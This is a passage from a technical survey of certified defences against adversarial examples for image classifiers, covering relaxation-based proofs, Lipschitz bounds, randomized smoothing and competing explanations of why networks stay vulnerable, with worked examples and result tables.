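The MNIST network trained on the bound has a true robust accuracy between 94.18% and 95.89%. Training on the bound reduced clean accuracy only slightly on MNIST, but it more than doubled the clean error on Fashion-MNIST. Training the MNIST network took five hours on one graphics card, 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

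Raghunathan and colleagues reported a weaker result for MNIST at the same radius, with a clean error of 4.2% and a proven limit of 35%. Much of the difference comes from the networks. Wong and Kolter's had four layers, two of them convolutional. When they trained a network of the smaller design on their own bound, the limit was 26%. Raghunathan and colleagues then applied both proofs to both small networks:

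| The network was trained on | Error under PGD | Limit from the SDP | Limit from the linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SDP bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| The linear-program bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each proof worked well only on the network trained for it. A limit of 99% for a network that an attack could fool on only 15% of digits mostly reflects the weakness of the proof rather than of the network. Users who receive a finished network may therefore be unable to certify it, even if it is robust.

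Later in 2018, the same three researchers reduced this problem in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They extended the SDP to ReLU networks of any depth and obtained meaningful guarantees for three networks that had been trained without regard to the SDP.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, went back to plain interval bounds, which are fast to compute and easy to train on. These bounds are loose on most networks, but with a suitable loss and a carefully chosen training schedule, the network adapts until they become tight. The resulting networks had better proven accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN than those trained by more sophisticated methods with more precise bounds. The method also gave non-trivial bounds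 on a reduced version of ImageNet.

Wong and Kolter also described how to use a certificate when nobody knows the correct label. Suppose a certificate shows that the network gives the same label to every image within ε of its input. If an attacker made that input by changing an original image by at most ε, the original gets the same label too, so the attack hasn't changed the network's answer. Flagging every image without a certificate therefore catches all successful attacks of this size, but it also flags some harmless images.

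### Dividing the margin by the slope

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a general theorem that converts a margin into a radius. Let c be the predicted class and j any other, with scores f_c and f_j. Choose a distance R, and let L_j(R) be the largest slope of f_c − f_j anywhere within R of the input x. The label can't change within

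min { R, (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j(R) },

where the minimum also runs over all the other classes j. For ℓ2 perturbations, the slope is the length of the gradient, and for ℓ∞ it is the sum of its entries' absolute values. The proof is short:

1. To change the label from c to j, a perturbation must reduce the gap f_c − f_j to zero.
2. The total change in the gap is the sum of the small changes along the straight line from x to x + δ.
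3. As long as this line stays within R of x, the gap can fall by at most L_j(R) per unit of distance.
4. The perturbation must therefore be at least as long as the gap divided by L_j(R), unless it is longer than R.

Anyone applying the theorem can try several values of R and keep the best result. A small R makes the slope bound tighter but also caps the radius.

The theorem uses the slope near x because the largest slope anywhere, the global Lipschitz constant, can be misleading. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes steeply between them. Take a classifier with one input whose score is +1 above x = 0.1 and −1 below x = −0.1, with a steep line of slope 10 in between. The input x = 1 lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Dividing its score of 1 by the global constant gives a radius of only 0.1. With R just below 0.9, the slope is zero throughout the neighbourhood,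 and the theorem certifies a radius of almost 0.9. (The theorem requires a smooth function, so the corners need slight rounding.)

Multiplying the layers' constants makes the estimate even worse. In the toy network, a change of at most ε in each input can change each hidden unit by 2ε, so the first layer has an ℓ∞ constant of 2. The second layer has a constant of 3, because its weights are 2 and −1. The product is 6, but the network's true constant is 4. The certified radius drops from 1/4 to 1/6, the same value that intervals gave, because both methods allow h₁ to fall by 2ε while h₂ rises by 2ε. The product here is 50% too large. If each of ten layers added that much excess, the product would be about 58 times the true constant.

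In their experiments, Hein and Andriushchenko found local constants up to eight times smaller than those from the global approach of Szegedy and colleagues, which would make the certified radii up to eight times larger. They worked out the ℓ2 bound for networks with one hidden layer and for kernel methods, which include support vector machines. For deeper networks, the amount of computation rises quickly because the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network separately. They also trained classifiers with a penalty on the slope, which increased both the certified radius and the size of the change an attack needed.

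Hein and Andriushchenko present their result as the first guarantee for individual inputs, although Katz and colleagues had proved the same kind of guarantee a few months earlier by exhaustive search. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem is new in giving a formula that applies to any smooth classifier.

A designer can also avoid estimating the constant by building the network from layers that never amplify a change. Each layer then has a constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate then requires only a single run of the network. But training still has to produce large margins, since a small constant doesn't help if the two highest scores are almost equal.

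### Voting under random noise

Most of these proofs follow the calculation through the network, so they are slow or loose for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this by changing the classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and combines the results.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took the proof from differential privacy, which limits the effect of changing one row of a database. They treated the image as a database and its pixels as the rows. With the right amount of noise, a perturbation of a stated size can change each class's average score only within the limit

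average before ≤ e^κ × average after + τ,

where the amount of noise determines κ and τ. The same limit holds with "before" and "after" swapped. Applying it to the top class and to its closest rival shows that the label is safe if

top average > e^(2κ) × rival average + (1 + e^κ)τ.

When κ = 0.5, τ = 0.01 and the rival class averages 0.15, the top class must average above 0.43. Lecuyer and colleagues applied the method to Inception, a large ImageNet network, and describe it as the first certified defence to work at that scale.

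Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that this guarantee was smaller than it needed to be and derived the best possible one. They start with any classifier f and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to every input value. The smoothed classifier g outputs the class that f is most likely to give to the noisy image. Suppose f outputs class A with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g keeps its label under every perturbation of ℓ2 length less than

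R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a Gaussian variable is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time. If p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A at least 0.9, the radius is at least 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

For two classes, the proof runs as follows:

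1. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. All we know about f is that it labels at least a share p_A of the original cloud A. The proof therefore has to cover the classifier of this kind that loses the most votes when the cloud shifts.
3. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics shows that this worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from x.
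4. The shift brings the cloud ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary, so the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
5. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the probability of A from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 50%. No proof that uses only p_A and p_B can give a larger radius, because the classifier in step 3 changes its label just beyond the certified radius.

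Random noise can support a proof, even though surviving random noise is weak evidence of an ordinary network's robustness, because the certificate covers only the vote g, not f. A tiny chosen change may still flip f's answer for the original image, but it hardly affects the vote, because nearly all the noisy copies lie far from that image. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, some 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. The distributions of noisy copies before and after the attack overlap heavily.

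The classifier f also has to recognise very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained it on images with the same amount of noise. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p_A, but it also hides more of the picture and lowers p_A.

### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
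2. Classify another 100,000 copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p_A that is wrong with a probability of at most 0.1%.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

To reach a limit of 0.90, about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies must agree. Even if every copy agrees, the limit is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Certified accuracy therefore drops to zero beyond that radius, however robust the classifier is. Certifying a larger radius at the same noise level requires many more samples.

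At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on full-size ImageNet images. Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the base classifier and certified 500 test images:

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The 49% comes from only 500 images, so its margin of error is about four percentage points. The paper also lists 19% at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5. This σ is probably a misprint, since 100,000 samples at that noise level can't certify a radius above about 1.9.

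Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can often make the classifier abstain by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The probability that this attack produces a wrong label is small.

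Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with a later version of Wong and Kolter's method on CIFAR-10, for ℓ2 perturbations. With the same small network design, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and its advantage grew with a larger network. They attribute this to the side effects of training on a relaxation, which can push many of a network's weights to zero.

### Norm, certainty, cost and scale

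| Method | Norm in the early experiments | Certainty | Cost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | ℓ∞ | Settles every case it finishes, barring rounding errors | Seconds to hours per input | 300 ReLU units, 5 inputs |
| Linear-program relaxation | ℓ∞ | Sound, but leaves some inputs undecided | 100 to 1,000 times ordinary training | Small convolutional networks |
| First SDP bound | ℓ∞ | Sound, but leaves some inputs undecided | About 8 hours per finished network | One hidden layer of 500 units |
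| Local Lipschitz bound | ℓ2 | Sound, but leaves some inputs undecided | A formula for each input | One hidden layer |
| Randomized smoothing | ℓ2 | At most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate | 110 seconds per ImageNet picture | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |

According to Cohen and colleagues, complete methods could handle networks with about 100,000 units by 2019, but only if training had restricted what those networks could learn. Smoothing was the obvious choice for a large network if its users could accept a small chance of error and an ℓ2 radius. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single colour value by half its range, but an attacker who changes every value in an ImageNet picture equally can move each one by only a third of one brightness step. The 49% result therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly, which is the threat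 that the ℓ∞ certificates for MNIST addressed.

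## 2016 to 2026: rival explanations of why the flips persist

No proof can certify a network as more robust than it is, so larger certificates need networks whose decision boundaries lie further from the inputs. Whether training can produce such networks depends on why the boundaries lie so close. The linear explanation of 2014 is that many small changes to an input add up, but a linear classifier with a gentle slope can still be robust. Since 2016, researchers have looked for the cause in the training data, the size of the network, the training algorithm and the features that networks learn.

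### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that extra input dimensions raise a linear classifier's score as well as the attacker's effect on it. They trained one linear support vector machine on MNIST 3s and 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel at either size.

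Their own explanation is that the boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose class A lies near (1, 0), class B lies near (−1, 0), and the second coordinate stays within 0.01 of zero. The boundary x₁ = 0 separates the classes at a distance of about 1. The boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 gives all these points the same labels, because 10x₂ stays within 0.1 of zero, but it passes within 0.1 of (1, 0). An attacker can cross it from there by lowering the second coordinate by just over 0.1, a larger change than any in the data.

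Tanay and Griffin calculated that tilting the boundary can have little effect on ordinary accuracy when the data are normally distributed. If the variance is 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁶ in the other, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classifier's labels for 0.2% of the data. The same tilt cuts the typical distance from the data to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

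Tanay and Griffin (2016) attributed the tilt of the decision boundary to overfitting. A few training images may be separable only along a direction in which the data vary little, and fitting them will tilt the boundary. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a close fit to individual examples, should then reduce the tilt. They trained classifiers on images of handwritten 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation and measured the angle between each classifier's weights and the line joining the class averages. The angle grew from 5% of a right angle at the strongest level to 92% at the weakest. Test error was lowest at intermediate levels and rose again at the weakest levels, where the changes that fooled the classifier became faint and noise-like, as they are for deep networks.

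One of their own results is evidence against overfitting being the whole cause. When they normalised each pixel first and chose the regularisation that worked best, test error was only 1.2%, yet the tilt reached 95% of a right angle. A strongly tilted boundary can evidently classify new images accurately. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) nevertheless built on the geometry and conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt.

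### Too few training examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a training set can be large enough for an accurate classifier and too small for a robust one. In their model, two bell-shaped classes with d inputs have centres θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. The standard deviation σ of each input is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough for a classifier with at most 1% error. For robustness to ℓ∞ changes of a fixed size ε, the number of examples needed lies between

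c ε²√d / log d and c′ ε²√d,

where c and c′ are constants.

An invented case with 10,000 inputs shows why. Let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, let σ be 5, and use a single example from the first class as the weight vector:

1. Each weight is +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5, so it is mostly noise.
2. In the score of a new example, most of this noise cancels. The score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, and the classifier is almost always right.
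3. An attacker with ε = 0.5 moves every input against its weight, so the noise adds up instead of cancelling. The score drops by about 20,000, and nearly every label flips.
4. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The same attack now lowers the score by about 5,800, and almost no labels flip.

The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. The proof also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models, since it uses one perturbation per class that works against every algorithm.

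Schmidt and colleagues found that the shortage disappears when every input is either −1 or +1. Rounding each input to the nearer value erases any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough again. MNIST digits are almost black and white, so rounding should help on them but not on colour photographs. As expected, a thresholding layer sharply reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST but made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

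Results on CIFAR-10 also showed signs of a data shortage. Under attack, an adversarially trained network correctly classified essentially all its training images but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87%, so it generalised well except under attack.

The extra images may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into ordinary error and instability, meaning changes in the predicted label within the perturbation set. Measuring instability requires no correct labels, and training on unlabelled images to reduce it improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple models more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers'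 errors on unperturbed inputs. Their result leaves open whether more data makes a classifier harder to attack.

### Learnable in principle, but not efficiently

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four mutually exclusive reasons why all known classifiers might be vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much data.
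- Finding one from limited data is possible but takes too much computation.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

They offered evidence against a data shortage as the explanation. A learner with unlimited time could test every candidate classifier on the training examples and keep the one with the fewest errors under attack. The number of examples this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the bell-shaped classes of Schmidt and colleagues, a number of examples proportional to d is enough.

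The two results are consistent because Bubeck and colleagues rule out only a need for astronomically many examples. A factor of √d is small by comparison, but for CIFAR-10 it would mean about 55 times as many photographs.

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task with two signals to show that computation can be the obstacle. A simple linear classifier can predict the label from the faint signal, but a small perturbation can erase it. The other signal is strong enough for a classifier to withstand large perturbations, but it lies in a few hidden directions where the data closely resemble random noise. They proved that any algorithm that learns from averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs exponentially many of them to find a robust classifier.

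There is no evidence that the robust signals in photographs are hidden in this way. Bubeck and colleagues pointed to the best CIFAR-10 defence's low accuracy under attack, but later networks did considerably better at the same radius, so the earlier result was not a computational barrier.

### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connected robustness to the number of parameters. Take n training examples with d inputs each and a model with p parameters. Some of the variation in the labels is noise, with variance σ². If the model's average squared error on the training set is at most σ² − a, then its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is, up to constants and logarithms, at least

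(a/σ) × √(nd/p).

The law assumes that smooth functions of the inputs rarely stray far from their average, as they do for bell-shaped data and many other high-dimensional distributions. For perfectly fitted random labels of +1 and −1, the proof runs roughly as follows:

1. A function with Lipschitz constant L must take values near +1 on some inputs and near −1 on others. At least one of these has a probability below about exp(−d/L²).
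2. The probability that one fixed function fits all n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. Among N such functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large.
4. A model with p parameters behaves like a collection of N functions with log N close to p. A fit is then very unlikely unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. If we ignore constant factors, a model with 50,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 55 for inputs scaled to a length of about 1. This lower bound falls to 1 only at about 150 million parameters.

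Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law suggests that robustness requires 1 to 10 million parameters if the digits effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions instead of 784. For ImageNet, a similar estimate gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks researchers had trained robustly had 0.1 to 1 billion.

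The law gives only a necessary condition, so a large network can still be fragile. The bound does not apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise. The law also concerns only the global Lipschitz constant, so it restricts certificates based on that constant more directly than those that use the slope near the image. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the result to models with several outputs and to training examples that depend on one another.

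### Features that are useful but fragile

Explanations based on overfitting, scarce data or small networks all imply that something has gone wrong in learning. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that networks are vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people don't notice. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, even one that a small perturbation can reverse.

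They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed perturbation of each input:

average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

If a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.3 and an attacker can shift its value by 1 in either direction, the worst-case average is −0.7. The feature therefore helps the classifier on ordinary inputs but misleads it under attack.

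To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training image a new label, either at random or by moving every class to the next one, so that cats become deer.
3. Use PGD to find a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most 0.5 that makes the network output the new label. Spread evenly, this moves each colour value by about two of the 255 brightness steps.
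4. Store the altered image with its new label.
5. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on the original, unaltered test set with the correct labels.

A person looking at the second training set would see cats labelled "deer". "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports the same experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

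| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels moved to the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative, because a network that relied on visible shapes would have learned to label cats as deer and scored close to zero. The 43.7% must come from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in unaltered photographs of the new class.

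In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the data. To replace each training image, they started from a randomly chosen image and changed it until an adversarially trained network responded to both images in the same way. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. As a control, they rebuilt the images with an ordinary network instead.

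| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under attack from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller radius. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability is "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features". They see this as a human-centred problem, because people decide which changes should not matter. They also expected different networks to learn the same fragile features and therefore share adversarial examples. Among five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled images were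 more often fooled by examples made for the original network.

Their analysis of normally distributed classes attributes boundary tilting to a different cause. Suppose two classes have centres (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.02 in the two coordinates. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 250. It makes almost no errors, but a change of about 0.1 moves a typical input across its boundary. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would need a change of 1, but it would misclassify 16% of ordinary inputs. Here the tilt makes the classifier more accurate, so regularisation that removed it would increase errors on ordinary inputs.

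### Bugs as well as features

Other researchers repeated and extended these experiments in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), a collection of replies in the online journal *Distill*. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others. Training on images with these perturbations did not produce a good classifier, so the perturbations carry no useful feature.

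Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can have other causes, but replied that useful fragile features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use. Both claims can be true, and together they make certification harder. A network that ignored every fragile feature might still have the kind of flaws Nakkiran described, and a certificate has to rule those out too.

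A perturbation towards "deer" may also make a cat look very slightly more like a deer, so robust features could contribute to the result with random labels. In another of the replies, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that this leakage accounted for a small amount of test accuracy. Leakage can't explain the result for labels moved to the next class, because there the visible features point to the wrong answer.

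The new network might also have copied the old one without learning anything about photographs, since every perturbation came from the old network. In their response to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be reproducing the old one's weights. It can copy only the features, and these must be useful on real images for the new network to classify them correctly. Nakkiran's perturbations support this answer, because they too came from a trained network, but the next network learned almost nothing from them.

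Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later tested whether the fragile features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they used methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. The fragile features were of little use there, while robust ones transferred well. They call the fragile features shortcuts that work only within one way of learning.

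This does not refute the 2019 result, since Ilyas and colleagues had defined usefulness as agreement with the label. A second finding challenges it more seriously, because networks trained without labels on the robust features alone still had little defence against AutoAttack. Removing non-robust features from the data is therefore not enough to make every kind of training produce a robust network.

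### What gradient training prefers

Training can also miss a robust solution that is just as accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple problem for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier instead, and only adversarial training finds the robust one.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that form clusters with nearly uncorrelated centres. They proved that gradient training leads to networks that classify new inputs well but whose predictions flip under small ℓ2 perturbations, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist. This remains true when the network has many more parameters than training examples.

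Two solutions can agree on the data but differ in robustness. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, whose centres lie at distance 1 from the origin in mutually perpendicular directions. A network has one ReLU unit per cluster, which measures how far an input extends in that cluster's direction. Its score is the sum of the class A units minus the sum of the class B units, so the score at the centre of a class A cluster is 1. An attacker can bring it to zero by lowering the correct unit and raising all 50 opposing units by about 0.02 each, a change of ℓ2 length 0.14. If every unit instead outputs zero for values below 0.5, all the centres keep their labels, but these small increases no longer affect the score. The easiest attack is now to halve the correct unit's input, which brings that unit's output and the score to zero. The safe radius therefore grows to 0.5 with the same number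 of units.

### Concepts that share directions

A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must store some of them in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm when few concepts are present at once, but an attacker can activate many concepts slightly so that their overlaps add up.

Suppose an input has eight values, one for each of eight classes, and a typical example has a single 1 and seven 0s. A network with eight hidden units can keep the values separate, and its safe ℓ2 radius, the size of the smallest change that can alter the label, is 0.71. A network with two hidden units can still label every example correctly by giving each class its own direction in a plane, 45 degrees from the next. Its safe radius is only 0.19, because changing each of the eight input values by less than 0.09 is enough to move the hidden values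 into the neighbouring class.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition in artificial tasks and found that superposition was enough to make networks vulnerable. The perturbations that PGD found aligned with the best ones calculated from the overlaps between features. Models trained on similar data developed similar overlaps, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

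The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, for perturbations up to a tenth of the average input's length. It also reports that vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99 with an estimate of the number of features per dimension, and that this estimate fell under adversarial training. But the survey notes that a formula for the best attack doesn't show that superposition is the source of vulnerability. The analysis of deep networks it discusses relies on correlations and doesn't apply the formula to features recovered from inside the network. Superposition has therefore been shown to cause vulnerability in small artificial models and remains a plausible cause in image networks.

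### Which explanations can hold together

Overfitting and useful features cannot both explain the same perturbation, because a direction that only fits accidents of the training set would not help on new images. Both causes can operate in the same network, however, since the relabelled training sets show that ordinary PGD perturbations carry a good deal of useful information, and Nakkiran's results show that other perturbations carry almost none.

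Data shortage and computational hardness also conflict as explanations if each is treated as the decisive obstacle for the same task. Milder versions are compatible, since a task may need both more images and a better algorithm. Fragile features help explain the data shortage. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a robust network has to ignore part of the information in each image, so it should need more images.

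According to the parameter law, a network may be too small for any smooth fit. Enlarging it makes a smooth fit possible, but gradient descent may still not find one because of the bias of training. Superposition is a separate reason to use wider layers, since fewer concepts then have to overlap.

| Main cause | What could enlarge certificates | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt from overfitting | Better regularisation | Nobody knows which kind works for deep networks |
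| Too few examples | More images, perhaps unlabelled | The number needed may grow with √d |
| Computational hardness | A different kind of algorithm | For some tasks, no efficient one may exist |
| Too few parameters | Larger networks | Larger networks are harder to verify |
| Useful but fragile features | Training that ignores them | Lower clean accuracy |
| Bias of gradient training | A different training objective | Each step takes more computation |
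| Superposition | Wider layers or fewer features | The evidence for large networks is indirect |

For photographs, the evidence is strongest for two explanations: fragile features and a shortage of data. If these explanations are right, better training could produce considerably larger certificates, but it would probably lower clean accuracy somewhat. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 0% to 70.9% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points.

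## 2015 to 2026: limits set by the spread and separation of the data

Training can push a decision boundary away from the inputs on one side, but this moves it closer to the inputs on the other. The space between classes depends on the data, so every task has a radius beyond which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. How good a certified accuracy of 60% is therefore depends on whether the highest possible is 62% or 95%.

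### How distinguishable the classes are

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived an early limit of this kind. They measured a classifier's robustness as the average ℓ2 length of the smallest change that flips its label. For two equally common classes and a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, they proved that

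average robustness ≤ ½ × distance between the class means + 2M × error rate,

where M is the greatest length an input can have. The proof is short:

1. The distance from an input to a flat boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of the weight vector. If the classifier makes no errors, the average distance is half the gap between the two classes' average scores, on the same scale.
2. The average score of a class is the score of its average input. The gap therefore depends only on the class means and can't exceed the distance between them.
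3. Misclassified inputs have scores with the wrong sign. Correcting for them adds at most 2M times the error rate.

An accurate linear classifier can be robust only if the class means lie far apart. Fawzi and colleagues call this distance the distinguishability of the classes, and point out that it is often small because inputs vary so much within each class.

They illustrate this with two-by-two-pixel pictures that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. A vertical line fills one column with 1s, and a horizontal line fills one row. Every pixel is also 0.05 brighter in vertical pictures and 0.05 darker in horizontal ones. Averaged over the two possible line positions, the classes differ only in brightness. Their means lie 0.2 apart, which limits the robustness of any error-free linear classifier to 0.1. An attacker can fool such a classifier by changing each pixel by 0.05.

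A quadratic classifier can be much more robust on the same pictures. The score (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) is 1 for every vertical line and −1 for every horizontal one, whatever the brightness. An attacker can bring it to zero only by making two diagonally opposite pixels equal, which takes a change of length 0.71.

Fawzi and colleagues then scaled every image to length 1 and trained support vector machines to distinguish handwritten 4s from 5s and CIFAR-10 aeroplanes from cars.

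| | Digits: test error | Digits: robustness | Photographs: test error | Photographs: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| Narrow radial kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |
| Average distance to the nearest image of the other class | | 0.72 | | 0.39 |

"Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations" (2015) concluded that classifiers are fragile because they are not flexible enough for the task. Its experiments on handwritten digits support this, but on photographs the flexible classifiers were hardly more robust than the linear one. Deep networks are even more flexible, yet attackers fool them easily.

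The 2015 theorems cover only linear and quadratic classifiers, and the quadratic limit is too loose to be informative here. It is 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs, but an accurate classifier must change its label somewhere between an image and the nearest image of the other class, so its average robustness already can't exceed 0.72 and 0.39 respectively.

### Two bell-shaped classes

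For bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes, a formula gives the exact limit for every possible classifier. Suppose the centres of two equally common classes lie 3 units either side of a flat boundary, and inputs vary around their centre with standard deviation σ in every direction. The lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve under ℓ2 perturbations of length up to ε (for ε up to 3) is

Φ(−(3 − ε)/σ),

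where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Standard deviation σ | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.003% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 50% |

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved a general version, for classes that share any Gaussian shape and for many kinds of perturbation set. In this case the argument has two halves:

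1. An attacker can move every input of one class by ε straight towards the other class, and do the same in reverse. The classifier then faces two bell-shaped classes whose centres lie only 3 − ε from the midpoint. Even the best classifier mistakes a share Φ(−(3 − ε)/σ) of these inputs.
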